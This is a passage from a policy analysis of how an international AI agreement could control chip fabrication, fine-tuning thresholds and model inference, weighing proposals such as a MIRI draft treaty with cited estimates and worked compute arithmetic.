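| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Over 90% |
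| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90% |

Judging by the last column, a rule on fast memory or advanced packaging could do the least damage to other industries. Most of the advanced logic goes into products such as phones and computers, but nearly all the fast memory and advanced packaging goes into AI chips. Memory has also become the most expensive part, making up 63% of AI chip component costs by the end of 2025, compared with about 14% for logic dies, according to Epoch AI.

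Belfield argues that this supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, restricts trade in a list of goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers. Belfield adds that the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that rivals have failed to enter several nearly monopolized markets despite the high profits.

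The number of firms shows how many companies an agreement would have to deal with, but Belfield assumed in September 2024 that the industry would stay concentrated. Output can also grow quickly without any new firms. TSMC's packaging capacity rose about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Growth like this keeps the number of sites manageable but greatly increases the number of chips that inspectors would have to track after they leave the factory.

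### Where the comparison with enrichment weakens

The plants that make advanced AI chips also make chips that nobody wants to restrict. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips. Epoch AI's figure of 12% is higher partly because it measures silicon wafers rather than chips, and AI chips are unusually large. By either estimate, most of the output of an authority that took over advanced fabrication would have nothing to do with AI. Enrichment plants can also serve peaceful or military ends, but in 1946 the nuclear power industry that would use them peacefully did not yet exist.

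Chips also wear out, or at least go out of date. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at a few years, whereas enriched uranium lasts far longer. Belfield concludes that chips are hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new ones soon falls behind. This argument is strong for companies trying to stay at the frontier. It is weaker for an agreement that aims to keep a fixed capability out of reach, because an old chip does as many calculations per second as it did when new until it breaks down, and better algorithms get more out of each calculation.

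Finally, in 1946 the American government owned the enrichment plants it was offering to hand over. Private firms own the chip plants, and the most important ones are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to Taiwan's existing one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan would find chip inspections harder to accept, because Beijing would jointly lead the coalition sending the inspectors and the plants are central to Taiwan's economy.

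### China's own production

China is the main reason to doubt that control of a few Western and Taiwanese firms would be enough. Li (2026) reported in July that domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, although Nvidia still leads in training frontier models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). In the autumn, Eric Xu of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

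Manufacturing limits these firms more than design does. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the only Chinese manufacturer able to make seven-nanometre-class chips, and chipmakers compete for its production lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November it said it expected the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

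Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing capacity of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output of about 23 million H100-equivalents. Memory is the tightest constraint. Huawei has relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. US export controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

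By these figures, China is losing the commercial race badly, but an agreement would have to consider the absolute amount of computing power. At the usual rate of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per H100 per year, one year's Ascend production could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP annually, which is 26,000 times the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow. Huawei's less mature software would lower the real figure, but hardly by enough to matter. A line that covered TSMC but not SMIC would therefore fail immediately.

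Current policy also makes it harder to draw a single worldwide line. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Belfield acknowledges that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to build its own supply chain. China still depends on foreign parts, which gives it a reason to consider an agreement that would restore access to them, but that reason will weaken as its domestic memory production grows.

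### Ownership, monitoring or a halt

States could control fabrication in three ways, each with a different legal status.

**International ownership** would make fabrication a reserved activity, as enrichment was in the 1946 plan. One body would own and run every plant that makes AI chips, and anyone else who made them would be in breach. Nobody seems to have worked out such a plan in detail. *How to Catch a GPU*, which compared eight proposals in July 2026, lists production caps, plant inspections and export controls among their measures, but not international ownership.

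If the international body took over the logic plants, it would also have to make processors for much of the world's phones and computers. It could avoid this by owning only advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where AI chips take nearly all the output. But Huawei has already partly worked around a shortage of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of its 2026 chips use slower, more ordinary memory. Huawei intends these chips for running models, some stages of which depend less on memory speed, so a monopoly on HBM would probably hinder training more than use.

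International ownership would not stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy would have spread the international authority's plants among several countries, so that a state that seized some of them would not gain a great lead over the others. An AI body that took over today's chip plants would have most of its capacity in Taiwan.

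Under the **monitored production** approach in Article VI of the MIRI draft, chip fabrication would be licensed rather than reserved. Firms and states would keep their plants, and the coalition's technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until it was installed in a declared data centre. Tracking would cover memory, logic, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

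Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to each other, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. A chip adds to a country's capacity for a few years, while a production line adds to it for much longer, and Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build an industry and then leave. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members would be refused by default.

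Proposals for inspecting chip plants borrow heavily from nuclear inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical scheme in which plants would report their stocks of advanced chips and chip-making machines, while inspectors would continuously monitor the exits and place instruments on the production line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds records of every component transfer, inventory audits and employee interviews. Under *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could also check that a plant made only authorised designs, or no more than a set number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspections could catch plants that left out agreed monitoring hardware.

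Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent, but it shows a limit of this approach. The treaty let American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories. They were looking for something the size of a lorry, whereas a chip fits in a hand. Inspectors who can see the design can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, but a guard at the gate cannot. So inspectors would have to work inside the plants, among trade secrets that governments and competitors want.

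*How to Catch a GPU* finds that controlling chip production is technically feasible today because it depends on only a handful of logic plants, packaging sites, memory makers and lithography suppliers. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at those sites. The paper also finds that a secret plant could not currently make frontier AI chips, since the necessary factory is too large and complex to hide. It considers only engineering, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and does not examine how China and the United States would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

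**A halt to production** would prohibit the fabrication of AI chips. The MIRI draft mentions it as a fallback in case monitoring cannot prevent smuggling. A halt would end the diversion of new chips, but the world would lose the benefits of those chips, and existing AI services would shrink as old chips failed.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a plant has shut down, but these methods cannot confirm that a running plant makes only phone processors. To enforce a halt, governments would therefore have to either close the advanced plants, at great cost to everyone who buys ordinary electronics, or keep inspectors inside them.

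The MIRI draft would also let its Executive Council take a step between monitoring and a halt, by capping the number of AI chips made each year at a level high enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth.

### What a small leak would amount to

Chip tracking would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose plants make a million H100-equivalents and monitors lose track of 1% of them. The missing 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 300 times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a training run.

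Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents, 1% of which would be 230,000. To keep the missing chips from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors could lose track of no more than about 33, or one in every 700,000.

This is the worst case, in which one group gets all the missing chips and makes them work together. Chips that disappear in small lots to scattered buyers are much less dangerous. A single site with 10,000 chips would also need about ten megawatts of power and a cooling plant that satellites can usually detect. Still, a state organising the diversion could split the chips among smaller sites and work on how to train models across them.

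Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can number and count them. Nuclear inspectors have to measure powders, gases and liquids, and every measurement has some error. The weak points in chip accounting are more likely to be false records, such as a plant reporting working chips as scrap. The MIRI draft therefore treats a defective AI chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

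### Why control of the plants lasts longer than a training threshold

More efficient algorithms let developers use smaller clusters, but making the chips still requires equally large plants with the same machines and suppliers. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, and thinks a method that avoids huge plants is unlikely in the near term.

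Better algorithms would still weaken the line in two ways. They reduce the number of missing chips an agreement can tolerate. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, the example's limit of 33 missing chips falls to 11 after one year and about 4 after two. Better algorithms also make older kinds of chip good enough for such a model. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that a secret plant making simpler chips will eventually become feasible. But it argues that inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden clusters before then, because even a simple plant is bigger than the cluster it supplies.

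Mechanisms that let chips do much of the checking themselves would take about four years to become widespread after firms had developed them, according to estimates that Ansari cites. Ansari warns that by the time the mechanisms had been developed and become widespread, the industry might no longer be concentrated enough for a few manufacturers to put them into every new chip. A government that wanted this option would have to start funding the research well before it needed the mechanisms.

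### Chips already sold

Even perfect control of new production would not cover the chips that customers already have. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China and the others to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Barnett considers chips already sold much harder to track than new ones, especially smuggled chips, which leave few records. Governments that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile chips secretly beforehand.

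Some people object that searching for old chips would be wasted effort because new ones will soon outnumber them, and Nvidia's current output gives this some support. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and the arithmetic supports this. If a state hid 10,000 H100s and half of the surviving chips failed each year, it would still have 33 after about eight years.

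The MIRI draft would have states register every cluster above its 16-chip limit, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Smaller holders might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that would cover sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and then those above 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would match the work to the inspectors' growing capacity but give cheats more time to hide smaller clusters.

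*How to Catch a GPU* considers the search for hidden data centres the part of an agreement most likely to fail. Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four below that size. The paper notes that its figure of 10,000 rests on this one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. It adds that if a state tried to hide its facilities, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

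### Breakout time

Control of fabrication changes what a state could do on the day it left an agreement. The consultants of 1946 expected a delay of two or three years if a state seized a power reactor. A state that seized its own declared data centres, however, would already have everything it needed to train a model. Under ideal conditions, a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over a day.

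Caps on chip output help only if they are very strict. For that training run to take a full year, a state could have no more than about 3,300 H100-equivalents in total, far fewer than it would need to run the AI services its people already use. A looser cap would keep the situation from getting worse but would not give other states much time to respond.

Removing both the chips and the industry that makes them would delay breakout much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for breakout. If states destroyed the old chips but kept monitored plants running, breakout would take somewhere in between. Logic dies leave the plant about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and a state that seized one plant would also need memory, packaging and machine parts, which now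 mostly come from other countries.

Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and accept the shorter breakout time so that people could go on using existing models. They rely on monitoring to reveal a breach quickly and on other states to act at once, if necessary by disabling the data centres. The location of the chips therefore matters as much as their number. Other states can easily watch a large declared site and cut off its power, but they would have no warning of a breach and no target if the same chips were spread across a hundred hidden buildings.

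## Fine-tuning and building on existing models

Controls on chips and large training runs target developers who train models from scratch. Most people who train models start from an existing one, and fine-tuning it takes far less compute than training the original did. Exempting all fine-tuning would leave a way around the training-compute threshold, while regulating all of it would put inspectors into hospitals, universities and small firms.

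### How later training adds capability cheaply

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both start from weights that already hold broad knowledge of language and the world, so the developer does not have to train the model to acquire it again. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or a second model scores the attempts to decide which to reward.

Model reuse means building one model with the help of another. One form is distillation, in which a new "student" model trains on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos describe several others, including kickstarting and model expansion. In kickstarting, a trained system demonstrates a task to a student that may go on to surpass it. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and trains it further.

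In an April 2026 survey, Ansari writes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. The figure comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who took it from a December 2023 paper, written before developers began using long reinforcement learning runs to improve their models. It is probably still right for light adaptation but too low for heavier work. Adapting the larger model in *Thomson* took about 14% as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3.

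Researchers disagree about how much this later training adds. Pistillo and Villalobos think fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general capability, though it can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. They also mention a method that drastically improved some results using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. DeepSeek's models suggest that heavier training can do more. The company made R1 by training V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning, and R1 is much stronger at mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3 × 10^24, so the extra training took at most roughly 10^24.

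The compute saved by distillation varies widely. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, while another student model took a fiftieth of the compute. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, which is reasonable if the teacher already exists and anyone can use it.

### How rules count later training

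The MIRI draft sets a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training and would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^23. None of the other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* puts a number on a post-training ban. According to the draft's notes, the limit is for models that predate the agreement, but the article itself covers every run after pre-training. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's definition of a run also leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. Negotiators would have to add a cumulative rule, and inspectors would then need to know a model's history. Ansari notes that people can strip or forge the records that show where an open-weight model came from.

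The European Union adds up the compute that a model's original developer uses to train it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a recital of the AI Act includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, up to deployment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that anything the original provider later does to the model counts as part of the same model, even after release.

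Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

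A developer who modifies a model enough to count as a new provider must document only the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and officials still assess each case. A later document from the Commission's AI Office also relates modifiers' duties to their control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

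The one-third test suits its purpose of sparing small firms unnecessary paperwork, but it would make a poor limit on capability because the allowance grows with the original model's training compute. A company could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP and stay below a third. Training a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would use three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

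Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower line for American rules, at 15% of the original training compute. Above it, regulators would add the later training to the model's total. They derive the figure from the observed relation between training compute and prediction error. Error varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so they look for a 2% fall to be confident of a real improvement. In the data they use, error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, and a 2% fall therefore takes:

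0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute before rounding up. The calculation concerns average error over general text, but a developer can greatly improve one skill through training without lowering average error by 2%. The rule would therefore miss the fine-tuning that matters most to an agreement about, say, pathogens.

For distilled models, they suggest that regulators account for distillation reducing training compute by up to tenfold, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP might count as 10^25. This addresses a problem with rules that apply only to marketed models. Ansari describes a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below it. The MIRI draft would prohibit the teacher, released or not. But it would still let developers use existing models as teachers, and nobody would review the training data of students trained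 with less than 10^22 FLOP.

### Weights that are already public

Limits on training come too late to control a model whose weights are already on the internet. Even if a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, Barnett thinks authorities might stop the weights from spreading but could hardly confirm that no other copies existed. For published models, the MIRI draft therefore restricts only large modifications, which require many chips.

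The agreement would therefore start from whatever open-weight models could do on the day it took effect. These models are already highly capable. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. If that gap persists and Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, then after a year of negotiation everyone could have models at least as good as today's best closed ones.

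Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes catastrophic harm. Under that definition, a developer who wants to publish weights has to test the model both with its safeguards in place and after determined fine-tuning. An agreement could require a license to publish models above some level of capability, but this would protect people only from models that had not yet been published.

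### A hospital and a developer

Suppose a hospital adapts DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, to summarise patient records. The adaptation uses 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of the original compute, which takes eight H100s about a day and a half. Suppose a company also uses 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, about 30% of the original compute, to make the same model a better general problem solver. This would take a thousand H100s 12 days at the usual rate, or about 17 days if they reached only 35% of their peak speed, as the chips did in the first reinforcement learning stage of *Thomson*.

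| Rule | Hospital, 10^21 FLOP | Developer, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Free | Banned, at ten times the limit |
| EU modifier test | Not a provider | Probably not a provider, at just under a third |
| 15% rule | Not counted | Counted, for a total of 4.3 × 10^24 |

None of the three rules would restrict the hospital. Their results differ for the developer, and only the MIRI draft would stop its work. Under the 15% rule, the new total would still fall below both the European and the American thresholds. The EU result also depends on an uncertain estimate of the original model's training compute. With the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues use for the same model, the developer's compute would be exactly a third of the original. Many companies keep their training compute secret, so anyone modifying a model would often have no better figure than an estimate.

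SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would not have covered the developer either. It would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if training the original had taken more than 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25.

### The four tests

On its own, a ban on large post-training runs fails the necessity test, because a developer could reach the same ability by training a new model, by distillation, or in some cases by running an existing model for longer. Some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, also need very little compute. The ban makes sense only as support for the training threshold, which the developer in the example would otherwise avoid by starting from a finished model.

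How easily outsiders could detect a run depends on its scale. Nobody outside the hospital would notice its run, but inspectors could find the developer's in a declared data centre. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than pre-training, though, because much of the work consists of the model producing attempts, which is the same computation as answering customers. For the smaller model in *Thomson*, the models that scored the answers ran on 32 separate chips beside the training cluster, and an agreement would have to specify whether such chips count.

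The line does best on separability. The hospital could use ten times more compute before it needed approval, and a hundred times more before it reached the MIRI draft's ban. Most adaptation for a single purpose is probably on this scale. The limit would mainly hurt governments and firms that want to adapt a model thoroughly to a national language or legal system. The larger model in *Thomson* used more than four times the limit.

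The limit's weakest point is its durability. If post-training becomes three times as efficient each year, the developer's result will take 10^23 FLOP after about two years and 10^21 after a little over six. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the hospital's allowance will be enough for the same result after three years. These rates describe training as a whole, and post-training could improve faster or slower. Scher and colleagues consider methods that make much better use of fine-tuning a major risk to their agreement.

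### Whether small-scale fine-tuning should stay free

One argument for leaving fine-tuning unrestricted is that it is so common. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that regulators could not practically track fine-tuning on that scale. Ansari also cites a study by Puri, who found that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous systems would significantly disrupt legitimate academic and business uses.

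Supervision would be especially awkward for a hospital because the MIRI draft's approval process would let an international body's staff examine patient records, though with safeguards such as logging. At 10^21 FLOP the hospital avoids this, but it would need approval if the technical body cut the threshold a hundredfold to keep up with better methods.

Unrestricted fine-tuning lets people get around limits on training, and it lets them do more as published models improve. Someone with a few chips could start from a very capable model, trained at someone else's expense, and add a narrow skill that its developers had left out or suppressed. Any FLOP limit loose enough to let a hospital fine-tune a model would also allow this.

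That objection is correct about the danger, but requiring a licence for small-scale fine-tuning would do little to reduce it. The people most likely to misuse a model would not apply for one, and governments cannot inspect every group of eight chips. The danger of small-scale fine-tuning depends mostly on the starting model, so governments would do better to control which weights developers publish. They would have to decide before publication, using tests that may miss capabilities that later fine-tuning can bring out.

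An agreement could reserve large adaptations for an international body instead of banning them. The body could adapt a model for a ministry or a national health service, and nobody else would need permission to exceed the limit. The state would have to hand over its training data, and sharing medical or court records might be a bigger concession than giving up the training itself.

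## Running trained models

Most of the everyday benefit of AI comes from inference, the running of a trained model. Proposals to ban or reserve large training runs therefore usually let people keep running existing models. The threshold regimes in current law that Ansari compared in September 2026 also attach no duties to inference.

### Why most proposals leave inference free

Inference takes up so much of the world's AI computing that an international body with the sole right to run models would have to take over most of the industry. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) cite Google's figure that inference accounted for 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. They also calculate that answering 137 million queries with BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, would emit as much carbon as training it did. A service with a billion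 queries a day would reach that point in a little over three hours.

Running a model also takes few chips, so governments would struggle to find everyone who does it. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which would fit within the MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes for such clusters. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, would take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the limit.

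Inspectors checking for the training of new models need to know what kind of computation the chips are doing, but to check for misuse of existing models, they may need to know what people asked. Scher and colleagues think training would be much easier to check for, and are unsure how difficult it would be to monitor inference. They also want countries that accept supervision to keep their AI services, to give them a reason to join.

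All of this depends on no existing model being dangerous merely to run. Barnett permits inference on existing systems for this reason, and counts a model as dangerous if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help people develop one that can. Scher and colleagues accept that if such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training. By typing a different request, a user can redirect a model from office work to weapons research far more easily than an operator could have altered a reactor in 1946.

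### More computation per question

A developer can improve a model's answers by spending more computation on each question, a practice called inference scaling. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or it may produce many answers and have a program pick the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this could make rules based on training compute ineffective, because a model trained below a threshold could perform like one trained far above it.

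Ord starts from earlier research which found that ten times more inference compute often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in inference is worth between half and all of a tenfold increase in training. Ord uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

The table applies this to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

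| Increase in compute per question | Equivalent at 0.5 | Equivalent at 0.7 | Equivalent at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10,000 times | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

The last row is Ord's own example, in which the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Even the lowest estimate in that row reaches the compute threshold used in California and New York. Ord also suspected in early 2025 that OpenAI's deep research tool already outperformed a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, although it was trained with less compute than that.

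Inference scaling helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers a person or program can check, such as mathematics and programming. It helps much less with questions a person would answer by intuition. So it does not turn a cheap model into a better one in every respect, but someone with one hard and valuable problem can use 100,000 times the usual computation on it.

Using more computation per task costs the user more, and Ord expects this cost to slow the spread of new abilities. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Barnett also suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

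That hope looks weak for single questions. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. An answer that used ten thousand times as much compute would take 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s would finish it in about 46 seconds at the usual rate of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train, but even at a hundredth of that speed the cluster would produce about 19 such answers a day. A research programme that needed millions of them would need a much larger site.

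Ord's main caveat is that the gains often level off. With many of the methods available in early 2025, a model reached a plateau that more compute could not get past, and raising the plateau took researchers a lot of work. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times more compute would probably waste most of it. But developers were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. In a theoretical model by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, accuracy rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, which gives a reason to expect steady gains that require rapidly increasing compute.

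As a possible fix, Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for some models. A rule could cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above 10^24 FLOP whose developer had trained it further to make good use of long running times. Ord admits this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The lower threshold might also become the usual one, because so many developers now train their models to reason at length. A model published without that training could come under the rule later, if someone else added the training.

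A deeper problem with counting inference compute towards the threshold is that regulators would have to supervise how a model is used as well as how it is developed. A training threshold separates models that might be dangerous from those that are not, whereas a total that includes inference depends on what each user does.

### Models that do AI research

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. The MIRI draft's permission for inference depends on this judgement, which developments in 2026 have weakened.

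AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results, the kind of work that inference scaling helps most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested whether its model, Claude, could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

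In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but errors in those ratings can't easily explain such a large rise.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic from outside, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, progress without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck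 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

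In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but added that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's researchers also have vast computing resources for experiments, most of which the MIRI draft would take away. A model that speeds up research there might help much less under an agreement. But Barnett's earlier study suggests that many innovations need only a few chips, and models that can program and run small experiments could look for more such innovations within the limits.

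If AI assistance doubled the rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9. In the earlier example, a cluster of 16 H100s would then be able to train the dangerous model after 2.4 years instead of 4.8. Restrictions on human researchers would not prevent this if people were still allowed to run models that did the research for them.

Negotiators therefore cannot safely assume that every existing model is harmless to run. The evidence of danger is strongest for one leading company's private models and weaker for the models most people use. This suggests a narrower rule, under which inspectors would monitor inference only at the companies that hold the most capable models. Barnett regards such monitoring, along with surveillance to stop anyone copying the weights, as the minimum response once a developer has made a dangerous model. Monitoring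 would be practical while only a few companies held the weights, but not after someone published them. The companies would also have a strong incentive to keep secret copies for their own use.

### Ways to restrict inference

Governments that wanted to control inference could limit how much of it people do, monitor what they use it for, approve the models they run, or reserve only the largest jobs for an international body. The table compares what supervisors would learn about users under each method and where each would fail.

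| Method | What supervisors would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering or speed limits | How much computing a user does, and possibly where | A small amount of computing can still do harm |
| Monitoring workloads | Who the user is and what they ask | Harmful and harmless requests can look alike |
| Approved-model lists | Which model a user runs | Users can misuse an approved model |
| Reserving very large inference | Who has a large job, and the job itself | Users can split a job into smaller ones |

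**Metering and speed limits.** Aguirre proposes building metering and speed limits into the chips, similar to the way many phones install only approved system software. A regulator would license a certain amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and the user would need new permission when it ran out. If the amounts were small, the regulator could stop a model almost immediately by withholding permission. The speed limit would restrain a single copy that worked much faster than people do, but the owner could run more copies unless the regulator limited the total as well.

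Metering would disclose the least information of the four, but it would give the regulator great power over users. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a cluster could still produce about 135 answers a second from a model like DeepSeek-V3, each using 10,000 times the usual computation. That would be more than enough for a large automated research programme, so a cap meant to prevent one would have to be much lower.

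**Monitoring workloads.** Under this option, AI providers would look for forbidden work such as designing biological weapons or improving AI. Many of the tools already exist, since companies identify their customers, count tokens and filter outputs. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. Ansari rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, and 15 of them build on technology already in commercial use.

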